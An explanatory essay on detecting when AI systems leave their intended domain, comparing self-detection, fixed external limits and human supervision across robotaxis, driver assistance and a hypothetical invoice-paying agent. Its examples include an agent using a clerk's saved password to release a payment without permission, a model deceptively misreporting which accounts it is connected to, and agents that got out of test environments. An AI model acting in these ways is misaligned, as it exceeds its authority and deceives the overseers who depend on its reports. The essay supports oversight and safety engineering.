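# Who Detects That an AI System Has Left Its Intended Operating Domain

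## What it means for an AI system to leave its intended domain

An AI system's intended operating domain is the set of conditions, inputs, tasks and permissions for which people designed, tested or approved it. A domain exit occurs when the system's situation or one of its actions no longer falls inside that set. A warehouse robot leaves its domain when it rolls onto a public street, and a medical chatbot tested only on questions about adults does so when a parent types in a baby's symptoms. Exits matter because the evidence that a system is safe comes from inside the domain and may be worth little outside it. The system itself, an external limit or program, or a human supervisor has to detect the exit.

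On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. The Next Web (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that nobody was hurt. The same day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars may operate, through weather controls and map changes. Four days later, it decided to recall the driving system in 3,791 vehicles.

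It is not obvious who should have noticed. The car was there, and its sensors detected the water. A rule in the map could have kept it off that road in heavy rain, and staff with a weather forecast could have called the fleet in beforehand.

### The domain on paper and the road outside

The driving industry calls a system's intended domain its operational design domain (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and whether particular traffic or road features are present. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. All the conditions must hold at once, so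 the same vehicle is outside its ODD if it drives around the base at night, even slowly.

The limits of an operational design domain (ODD) need not match the limits of what the system can do. SAE notes that manufacturers may also consider revenue or risk management when setting the ODD. They also revise it as the technology improves. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reported that the company's system already coped with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that the company was extending it to snowier weather. The same kind of snowstorm can therefore be outside a system's ODD one winter and inside it the next.

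The operational domain is a different thing: the conditions that vehicles actually meet. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, turns the distinction into set theory. Each attribute of the surroundings, such as the road type or the presence of pedestrians, becomes a variable. The operational domain is every combination of values that those variables can take. The ODD is the subset of combinations in which engineers designed the system to operate safely, and the "current operational domain" is the one combination that the car's sensors measure here and now. Shakeri's example is a system that may drive only on motorways, without pedestrians, at less than 60 km/h. Monitoring its ODD means evaluating one expression, over and over:

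current conditions ∈ ODD ⟺ (road = motorway) ∧ (pedestrian present = false) ∧ (speed < 60 km/h)

A pedestrian steps onto the motorway, the middle term turns false, and the car is outside.

Determining whether a system has left its operational design domain (ODD) is difficult largely because of what the specification leaves out. Shakeri adopts what he calls a permissive assumption, under which the system may operate at any value of an attribute the specification doesn't mention. Under that assumption, a flooded road is inside the ODD if the specification doesn't mention standing water. San Antonio may have been a case of this sort, with the car inside its ODD but in conditions it could not handle. Waymo described its interim fix as excluding "additional operating conditions", which suggests that the approved scope had included them until then, and the company did not call the event an ODD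 exit anywhere in its filing.

The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022) proposes that an ODD include only attributes that the system can measure and observe or, failing that, that something outside the vehicle can observe for it. This is sensible, since nobody can enforce a limit that nothing detects. The ministry accepts the strange consequence that attributes the system cannot detect drop out of the ODD. A car that cannot gauge water depth would then have no depth limit, even though it may still encounter deep water.

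SAE also doesn't treat every lapse in the conditions as an exit. In one of its examples, a highway system requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by using its map or the vehicle ahead until they return. When they fade again a little later, for longer, it hands over to the driver. The system itself determines when the change is serious enough to count as an exit, so in driving, the detector partly defines the boundary it checks.

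### Conditions, competence and authority

The domain of a language model, or of an agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools), depends on its purpose, instructions, tools and permissions, and has little to do with weather. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company sets up an agent to match suppliers' invoices to purchase orders. The instructions cover typed invoices in English for less than $5,000. The agent can read the accounts and draft payments, but only a human clerk may release the money.

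A supplier sends a photograph of a handwritten invoice in Korean. This is a conditions exit, because the agent is now operating outside its stated conditions. It may read the invoice correctly, but nobody has checked that it can.

The next invoice is typed, in English and for $900. It bills for part of a delivery and applies a discount retroactively to two earlier orders, and the agent gets such calculations wrong about half the time. This is a competence exit, because the invoice meets every stated condition but the agent can't do the task reliably. The San Antonio flood was also one if the approved scope included that road in that weather. SAE lists flooded roads among the conditions that even a Level 5 system, which by definition has no ODD to leave, might not be able to handle, in which case the car would pull over and wait.

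Then the clerk goes on holiday. The agent finds the clerk's saved password and releases a payment itself. This is an authority exit because the agent acted without permission.

Suppose this payment goes to the right supplier, for the right amount, on the due date. The agent was competent but unauthorised, and anyone who checked only the quality of its work would approve it. In the case of the backdated discount, the agent had full permission to draft the payment but drafted it incorrectly, so a check on permissions alone would miss the error. Greater ability should make competence exits rarer, but it does not by itself prevent authority exits and may make them easier. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 needed skill to do so.

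Shakeri's problem of silence is worse here, because instructions in ordinary language leave nearly everything unmentioned. Nobody wrote "do not use the clerk's password", so on a permissive reading the agent was allowed to use it. That is absurd, and people would normally rely on the agent to infer the prohibition. A fixed list of allowed tools, by contrast, forbids anything not on it. This requires no inference, but it also blocks harmless tools that nobody thought to list.

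### Who has the job of watching

SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 by which parts of driving the human does and which the machine does. One of those parts is monitoring for the limits of the operational design domain (ODD).

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver supervises constantly and watches for the limits of the feature's intended domain. The driver also decides when it is appropriate to have the feature switched on. A Level 2 feature cannot recognise some events at all, so the driver cannot rely on it to give a warning.

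At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its ODD and becomes responsible for determining whether it is about to leave that domain. If so, it issues a "request to intervene" to a person who need not have been watching the road but must be ready to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If nobody responds, the vehicle may have a last resort, such as stopping in its lane. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition notes that French traffic law also requires the takeover request, even when the system only anticipates that its conditions of use will probably no longer be met.

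At Level 4, no human has to be ready to take over driving. When the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the system brings it to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE International's (2026) September revision, published under the same title, describes Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, "with human driving not needed to mitigate risk".

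The usual paraphrase, "safe stop", implies too much, because under the 2021 text the car may halt in its current path, pull out of the traffic lanes, or drive back to its depot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous for this reason. The difference matters to drivers behind the car. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo robotaxis could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo announced the same day that it was suspending its service (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

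Five days later the company paused rides in the Bay Area again, this time ahead of a forecast storm (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). People set that limit before the storm arrived. A driverless taxi service is a Level 4 operation, in which the system is responsible for its own limits. But Waymo's staff were also watching, and in April they had changed the limits within a day of the car's mistake.

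SAE's levels deliberately describe who should watch, so they are not evidence that anyone does. In SAE's own example, a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers for the missing evidence. They have to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then hands control to a driver or reaches a safe state.

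### Evidence, rule, verdict

Every detector of exits receives some evidence, applies a rule to it, and returns "inside" or "outside". A geofence, a geographic boundary that the vehicle may not cross, checks whether the vehicle's position lies within a line on a map. The driver of a Level 2 vehicle judges from the view through the windscreen. A guard classifier, a separate model that checks another model's work, applies a rule learned from examples to a proposed action. When an agent checks itself, the evidence is whatever text and tool results it has.

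In San Antonio, the car detected the water in time, according to Waymo. The failure was in its response, because on faster roads the system might slow for a flooded lane without stopping. Better sensors alone might not have changed that.

Three quantities describe how well a detector works. The miss rate is the share of real exits that it labels "inside". The false alarm rate is the share of cases inside the domain that it labels "outside". Delay is the time between an exit and the detector reporting it.

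A detector's miss rate is a share of exits, while its false alarm rate is a share of all other actions. When exits are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are exits, a detector with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate catches 9 exits and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real. A person who has to investigate every alarm may well stop looking carefully, and then the combined miss rate of detector and reviewer rises even if the detector performs as before.

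Many detectors produce a score and compare it with a threshold. A stricter threshold results in fewer misses but more false alarms. For language models, the score is often the model's own stated confidence, whose reliability depends on its calibration and discrimination, which researchers measure separately.

A detector with excellent error rates can still fail if it is too slow. According to *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on supervised driving, a human may begin to respond within a fraction of a second of a hazard becoming visible, or may take tens of seconds when the situation calls for thought. At 40 mph, a car travels about 9 metres in half a second and 180 metres in ten seconds, by which point it may have reached the hazard. For a software agent, delay is often better measured in steps. If the agent has already released a payment, detecting the problem a minute later is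 useful mainly for recovering the money.

### When the model writes the evidence

Some detectors get their evidence from the model they check. The simplest method is to ask the model whether it is still within its task. A manager who reads an agent's summary of its day's work is doing much the same. Any misreport, meaning a false account by the model of its situation, ability or actions, then becomes part of the detector's evidence.

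Suppose the invoice agent is meant to work in a practice copy of the accounts, but someone has connected it to the real ones by mistake. The agent reports that it is in the practice copy. This could be any of three kinds of misreport.

It could be an honest error. The two copies have nearly the same name, and nothing that the model has seen tells them apart.

The model may be reasoning with bias, reading the evidence selectively so that it supports continuing the task. For example, transactions with today's date point to the real accounts, and a folder called "demo" points to the practice copy. In its written reasoning, the model discusses the folder at length and skips the dates.

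Or it could be deliberate deception: the model has worked out that the accounts are real, and it reports otherwise.

The manager sees the same sentence in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Clearer labels would probably fix the honest error. They may do less against biased reasoning, because the model can discount the new label as it discounted the dates, and asking it several times helps little if its errors all lean towards carrying on. If the model is being deceptive, it may respond to a better question with a more convincing lie.

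The accounts server keeps a record of which copy the agent connected to. A detector that reads this record will reach the right answer whatever the reason for the misreport, as long as the agent cannot edit the record. Other evidence is less reliable than the server's record but more reliable than the agent's own report. For example, a guard classifier that reads a command before it runs is reading text the model wrote, but the command has to be the real one to have any effect. The comment explaining the command's purpose is less reliable because it can be false without changing what the command does.

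Independent evidence is easiest to find for authority exits, because permissions and connections leave records. Server logs don't show whether the agent understood the discount clause, so a detector of competence exits has to test the result afterwards, compare the task with earlier failures, or ask the model.

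## The case for the system detecting its own exit

One argument for self-detection is that the system processes more information than outside checks do. A driving system processes every camera frame, and an agent processes every tool result before it chooses its next action. A supervisor usually sees only a sample, and later. A fixed limit, a rule enforced outside the system, checks only the variables written into it. The system can also respond at once, while a human may need several seconds to take over.

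A more ambitious claim is that a system may recognise an exit that nobody listed. Suppose a supplier sends the invoice agent a bill in Deutschmarks, which Germany stopped using in 2002. Nobody thought to write a rule to block such a bill, and the clerk may not open the file for a week. The agent processes the word "Deutschmarks" when it first reads the bill and could stop at that point.

Developers of language models have a further reason to want a model to detect when it has left its intended domain. Once an agent gets past a network block, the block no longer constrains it, but its training still affects how it behaves. In 2026, one research model stopped its own attack.

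### What the driving rules require

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) makes the system responsible for detecting its own exit. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that drives at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. The system may activate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The weather and the road must allow it, the driver must be belted in and available, the data recorder must work, and the system must have passed its own self-check. If any of these conditions is no longer met, the system must generally ask the driver to take back control immediately.

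The regulation also requires the system to "recognise all situations" in which it must hand over. The regulation's next sentence narrows this broad duty in practice by requiring the manufacturer to declare the types of situation that trigger a handover. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. An approval test can check declared types like these, but it can hardly check the types nobody thought to declare, where self-detection is supposed to be most useful.

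The regulation requires the system to monitor how far its sensors can detect objects. It can do this by confirming that, since the car started, it has detected at least one object as far away as the manufacturer says it can. If fog then shortens that range, the system can slow down and keep operating. The regulation sets a minimum forward range of 150 metres for a top speed of 130 km/h and 60 metres for 80 km/h, so a car that can detect objects only 60 metres ahead is too fast at 130 km/h but may be fine at 80.

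When the system needs to hand over, it issues a "transition demand" and keeps driving. The warning has to escalate within four seconds. If the driver has not responded after ten seconds, the system may start a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s² and ends with the car at a standstill. It may start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the car covers 150 metres of visible road in about four seconds, so a ten-second handover is too slow for a hazard the sensors have just detected, and the system has to deal with it itself.

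Self-detection matters more when there is no driver to call on. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles require the system to recognise the boundaries of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when a condition is no longer met, and anticipate exits. It must recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and road type. When the vehicle reaches a boundary, it must stop in the safest possible place and warn its remote operator, if it has one.

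Regulators are extending this approach. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027. According to session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. If so, the evidence that a car can recognise its own limits will come largely from the company that built it.

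### Forecasting the exit

A car that waits until it is outside its ODD has waited too long, so the system needs a forecast. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, set one out. The system measures its ODD variables, such as visibility, traffic and tyre pressure, and uses a statistical model to project them a few steps ahead. Ten steps of half a second would give it five seconds. It then computes

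Pr(conditions at time t + k are outside the ODD | data up to time t)

and compares the result with two thresholds. Above the lower one it issues a standard warning, and above the higher one a critical warning.

The same forecast can also catch some exits that nobody listed. At each step, the system compares what it measures with what it predicted. If the measurement was very improbable under the forecast, the system warns the driver, whether or not any rule mentions the cause. This works only for variables that the system measures, and the evidence is a simulated case study, but it lets the system recognise unfamiliar conditions by a definite calculation.

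The limits themselves may be in the wrong place. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) studied a self-parking car. They traced each hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, to measurable conditions, such as rain, fog and low light. A probabilistic model combines live readings of these conditions with what engineers know about the detector's data and testing to estimate how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is. Where simulations show the car failing inside its stated limits, a learning algorithm redraws those limits. This turns a competence exit that engineers have already found in simulation into a conditions exit, which is much easier to detect.

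### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An invoice agent has no sensor that measures its own competence, so researchers look for a number, in or around the model's answers, that correlates with its chance of being right.

The most direct source of a confidence estimate is the model's output probabilities. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software can read these values. On a multiple-choice question the answer is one letter, so that letter's probability serves as the confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) started much of the later work by showing that Anthropic's larger models of the time were well calibrated in this format. When such a model gave a letter a probability of 80%, the letter was right about 80% of the time.

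Confidence is harder to measure in free text. *CalibraRL* (2026), a method for training models to answer from documents or say "I don't know", uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer. This takes little extra compute because it needs no extra questions or repeated answers, but the average can hide an error. Suppose the invoice agent writes ten tokens, nine with a probability of 0.99 and one, the amount of the discount, with a probability of 0.30. The average is a safe-looking 0.92, even though the only token that matters is probably wrong. A model may also get a low score because it splits its probability between two correct wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

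Another approach is to ask the model how confident it is. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used a second prompt to request a whole number from 0 to 100. Kadavath and colleagues used a hybrid method that they called P(True). After the model proposed an answer, they showed it the question and answer together, asked whether the answer was true, and read the probability it gave to "True". Keeping only answers that scored above 0.5 improved accuracy on trivia, arithmetic, code and other tasks. But the models tended to find their own answers plausible, which made the judgement harder.

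For an agent, it matters when the model is asked how confident it is. Before the task, no damage has been done, but the model has to judge work it hasn't done yet. Afterwards, there is a definite answer to inspect, but there may also be a payment to recover.

Comparing repeated answers provides a check without asking the agent for a number. If the agent calculates the discount ten times from a fresh start and gets $812 seven times, the agreement is 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues found that a related method, showing the model many of its own answers before asking it to judge one, could significantly improve P(True). But if the agent misreads the discount clause in the same way each time, all ten runs agree on a wrong amount. Ten runs also use about ten times as much computing, which reduces the system's speed advantage.

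The remaining source is the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and choosing a token. Researchers collect questions, have the model answer each one many times, and record what fraction of the answers are right. They then train an added output to predict that fraction from the activations at the end of the question, before the model has written any answer. Kadavath and colleagues called this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know". They trained it on questions without supporting documents, yet it also rose when they supplied a relevant one. This response to new evidence supports the claim about access.

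It is less clear that P(IK) measures anything private to the model. The model might just be learning which questions are hard, which an outside classifier could also learn. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability trained on different data, and found each slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's. If the effect stays small in stronger models, the case for self-detection rests more on speed and access than on any special insight.

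### The threshold for stopping

A confidence score needs a rule that turns it into a decision. Let success gain G, let failure lose L, and let stopping gain and lose nothing. If the chance of success is p, acting yields on average

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive exactly when

p > L/(G + L).

If G = 1 and L = 9, one wrong payment loses as much as nine correct ones gain, and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.9. A system with a confidence of 0.95 goes ahead because it calculates an expected gain of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 per attempt. If it actually succeeds 70% of the time, its average result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 per attempt, and it would have done better to stop every time. The system applied the rule correctly, but its confidence was too high, an error that measurements of language models often find.

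If the score still ranks tasks well, an engineer can fix the problem by moving the cut-off to the point where the actual success rate reaches 90%. This requires many past cases. There may be thousands inside the domain, but there are few or none outside it, where the fix is most needed, so the new cut-off is least reliable there.

Stopping usually causes some loss too. If that loss is S, the threshold falls to (L − S)/(G + L). With S = 1 in the same example, the system should go ahead at anything above 0.8. For a car in a fast lane, S may be large, and it depends on who takes over. Ríos Insua and colleagues therefore have the system forecast the driver's state and use it to compare the expected value of continuing to drive, handing over and making an emergency stop. Handing over may be the worst of these options if the driver is falling asleep.

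A model may already have a confidence threshold for answering that nobody chose. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers took the model's output probabilities and rescaled them on a separate set of questions to better match its accuracy. This rescaled confidence closely tracked the model's error rate and was the best predictor of whether it would decline to answer when given that option. Although its instructions set no threshold, GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was 77%. Under the rule above, that threshold fits a system for which a wrong answer does about 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. This may be reasonable for a quiz, but a company for which the ratio is nine would want a considerably higher threshold.

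### Training a model to abstain

Training can lead a model to answer every question even when it produces a good confidence signal. If a wrong answer and no answer both score zero, then L = 0, the threshold is also 0, and any guess is worth making. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier argument that common training methods reward guessing in this way.

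The goal was a single model that would follow whatever accuracy target the user put in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, a target of p requires a penalty of p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer, which is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. Researchers had already tried training with these penalties, but the model had ignored the target.

He and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. The model attempts each question several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half abstain. With a target of 0.5, the rewards are −1 and 0, which normalize to −1 and +1. With a target of 0.9, the rewards are −9 and 0, which also normalize to −1 and +1, so the model cannot learn from the larger penalty. Only groups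 with a mix of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

They fixed this by dropping the division. Very large penalties at high targets could then dominate the training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards at those targets in a way that leaves the threshold unchanged.

In tests of a small model (4 billion parameters) on eight sets of questions, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%. The model had clearly learned to respond to the target, but 81% is well short of 90%. At the stakes in the example, an accuracy of 81% still loses about 0.9 per answer (0.81 − 0.19 × 9), so this model would do better to decline every question. A larger model might get closer to 90%.

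Training the model to abstain may not be the best way to use its confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compared such training with two alternatives in a 14-billion-parameter model. One was a filter that passes an answer only if its calibrated confidence is high enough, and the other was a learned answer selector. The clearest result was on a set of trivia questions, where the selector let through more answers than the filter did and a smaller share of them were wrong.

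It also matters how a model declines. To score its models, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* used another model to sort their replies into answers, abstentions and claims that the question was unanswerable for lack of information. The clerk would want the same distinction, because an invoice with a missing page has to go back to the supplier, whereas one the agent can't handle needs a person.

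### Being able to stop

Correctly detecting that it has left its domain does not help a system unless it can then stop. In 2026, one model's abort command failed. A stop command passes through software like any other action, so engineers have to test it too, including in the conditions where the system is likely to need it.

The system also needs a safe state to stop in. For a car, this is a standstill, preferably out of traffic. Regulations make it hard for the car to leave that state by accident. Under UN Regulation 157, the driver must restart the engine before the system can drive again. Under European Union rules, a fully automated vehicle must remain stopped until its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone.

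Software often has no obvious equivalent. If an invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, the accounts still show the bill as unpaid, and someone may pay it again. Finishing the step may then be safer than stopping partway through. Engineers can avoid this problem by grouping actions so that either all or none take effect, or by having the agent work on drafts. Our example agent, which may only draft payments, can stop at almost any point without harm.

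The system also has an incentive to keep going when it should stop. Abstention training removes this incentive for questions with a known answer, but an agent works through long tasks, and a developer who scores only completed tasks teaches it that stopping is a failure. The 0.9 threshold is then only nominal, because the training has in effect set L to zero.

### Can a system outside its domain tell that it is outside?

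An objection to self-detection is that the same unfamiliar input that spoils the system's work may also spoil its judgement of that work, so a system outside its domain could be the least able to notice that it has left.

Defenders of self-detection reply that recognising an unfamiliar situation can be easier than handling it. A person who can't read Korean can still tell that a page of it isn't in English. A car that can't find the lane lines in thick fog can still detect that failure. Waymo's car in San Antonio detected the water but responded badly. Kadavath and colleagues also found that self-evaluation improved with model size, and suggested that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them. If that still holds, stronger models should become better at evaluating their own work, although they will also take on harder work.

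The evidence from unfamiliar tasks is mixed. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on arithmetic, code and story completion, it did much better than chance at separating the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't. But its probabilities were poorly calibrated, so a system that stopped whenever the probability fell below 0.9 could stop far too often or far too rarely. More worryingly, accuracy and calibration both dropped significantly when they replaced one of the options in a multiple-choice question with "none of the above", and noticing that none of the expected answers fits is close to what detecting an exit requires. These were 2022 models, and later ones may well do better.

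The reply is strongest when the input looks strange, as the Korean invoice does. The backdated discount doesn't look strange, so the agent can catch it only if its confidence tracks its real success rate on ordinary-looking work.

A confidence threshold won't stop an agent from misusing the clerk's password. An agent that is 99% sure it is paying the right supplier clears the 0.9 threshold and goes ahead. It will stop only if it also checks whether it has permission, or if somebody has counted the breach itself among the harms of acting.

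## The case for fixed limits outside the system

If the bank releases money only after someone presses a button on a device the clerk carries, the invoice agent that has found the clerk's password can draft a payment but cannot send it. This holds even if the agent has concluded that it is paying the right supplier and that the clerk would approve.

The main argument for fixed limits is that they work independently of the model. A map boundary, a blocked network or a missing permission has the same effect even if the model's assessment or report of its situation is wrong, so nobody has to work out whether a misreport came from honest error, biased reasoning or deception. An engineer can also test the limit without the model, by sending a forbidden request from the agent's account and confirming that it fails. Where the limit blocks an action before it happens, it prevents the exit, so there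 is no detection delay.

### Building a limit

To build a fixed limit, engineers choose variables they can measure and write the domain as a list of conditions that must all hold. They check each condition using a source the model does not control, and they decide in advance what safe state the system falls back to when a condition fails.

A hypothetical robotaxi might have these four conditions:

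| Variable | Condition | Source of the reading | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Inside the mapped area | Satellite receiver | Stop before the boundary |
| Road type | Residential or city street | Stored map | Take another route |
| Rainfall | At most 10 mm per hour | City rain gauges | Pull over, accept no new rides |
| Speed | At most v | Wheel sensors | Brake to v |

The speed limit v could be a single number, but a safe speed depends on the rain. Yu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles*, calculate it from how far the car's lidar, a laser range sensor, can detect objects. Rain weakens the returning laser light and so shortens that distance. The car must be able to stop within it, which gives

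D = (v + ρa)² / (2μg) + vρ + ½ρ²a

where D is the detection distance, ρ the response time, a the most the car might accelerate before it responds, μ the friction of the road and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²).

Suppose ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and μ is 0.5. In light rain, with a detection distance of 60 metres, v is about 47 mph. In heavier rain that cuts the distance to 30 metres, v drops to about 31 mph, even if the friction stays the same. At 9 mm of rain per hour, a car doing 40 mph on an approved street would then pass the other three conditions but still be outside its domain, so it would have to slow down. At 12 mm per hour it would have to pull over. Yu and colleagues also cap the speed at a rough estimate of the speed at which the tyres would start to slide on a film of water.

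For such a check to work in practice, the software has to treat the rainfall condition as failed if the rain gauges stop reporting. Otherwise, a broken gauge would allow driving in any storm. The car also has to start braking before it reaches the edge of the map. At 31 mph, braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs about 49 metres to stop, so the line that triggers braking must be at least that far inside the edge.

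The source of the reading matters as much as the threshold. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, so the software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough depends on images from those same cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examined nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

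Neither a separate fog sensor nor a city weather feed would share that fault, but the weather feed would miss low sun shining into one car's cameras. An independent source still has to measure the relevant condition at the car's location. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), to list the low-visibility conditions in which FSD keeps driving, those in which it hands control to the driver, and those it cannot recognise. Only a limit based on another source could help in conditions that FSD cannot recognise.

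### Restricting where and how people deploy a system

Robotaxi companies usually start with a small service area and then expand it. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and told the regulator it planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. A service area is easy to enforce because the dispatch software can refuse any trip that starts or ends outside it.

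For a software agent, the closest equivalent of a service area is network isolation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default. The only connection out should lead to the model, with the keys for that connection kept outside the sandbox. Anthropic has also set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it.

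An allowed-tool list restricts actions in the same way. The invoice agent might have three tools, for reading invoices, reading purchase orders and drafting payments. Software between the model and the accounts rejects any other request. But even a short list can permit many actions if one of the tools is broad. If someone adds a command line so that the agent can rename files, the agent may be able to run almost any program on the machine.

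Medical device law limits use by purpose. In 2018, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease. The EU AI Act similarly defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions, and it requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions.

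These rules define a domain and assign responsibility for staying in it, but they do not detect when a system has left it. US doctors may generally use a device outside its authorised purpose if they judge that it will help a patient. A manufacturer can make part of the legal limit fixed by having the software reject patients whose date of birth makes them too young. The condition about earlier diagnoses is harder to enforce, because another hospital may hold the record.

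### Driver assistance outside its design conditions

Since a crash in Florida in May 2016, people have disputed whether a limit should exist only in the manual. A Tesla using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a truck crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had warned owners not to use Autopilot on roads with occasional intersections, like this one. But the software still allowed automated steering there at up to 90 mph, BloombergNEF reported.

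The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded in September 2017 that the system's "operational limitations" had played a major role, according to Fortune (2017). It recommended that carmakers add a safeguard to stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for, and that federal regulators verify that the safeguards are in place (NTSB, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*).

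The board sent the recommendation to six carmakers but had no power to enforce it. Four years later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk, urging Tesla to limit where Autopilot could operate, as PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021) reported. The other five companies had replied with descriptions of what they were doing, but Tesla had not officially responded, according to IndustryWeek.

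According to All Global News' *NTSB Chair Urges Elon Musk to Redesign Tesla Autopilot*, Tesla argued that design-domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver is responsible for deciding where to use them. This fits SAE's division of roles, but it only addresses who is responsible, and the NTSB was asking what would prevent another crash.

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), from the regulator NHTSA, analysed 956 reported crashes and found 467 that fell into three patterns. In 211, the Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off the automatic steering. In the other 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for instance in the wet. NHTSA noted that drivers were using Autopilot in such conditions outside Tesla's own recommendations.

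These figures support limiting Autopilot's use, but not necessarily by location. A rule that switched Autopilot off on slippery roads might have prevented some of the 145 crashes, while a geofence would not have stopped drivers from using it on a wet motorway inside the permitted area. The largest group of crashes was mainly a problem of driver attention. NHTSA did not report miles driven, so its figures do not show how much riskier Autopilot was outside its design conditions than inside them.

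In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a software update meant to make warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. According to Teslarati, the update also suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another the same day into whether the remedy was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) listed 20 crashes and noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. That part therefore still depended on the driver to keep the limit in place.

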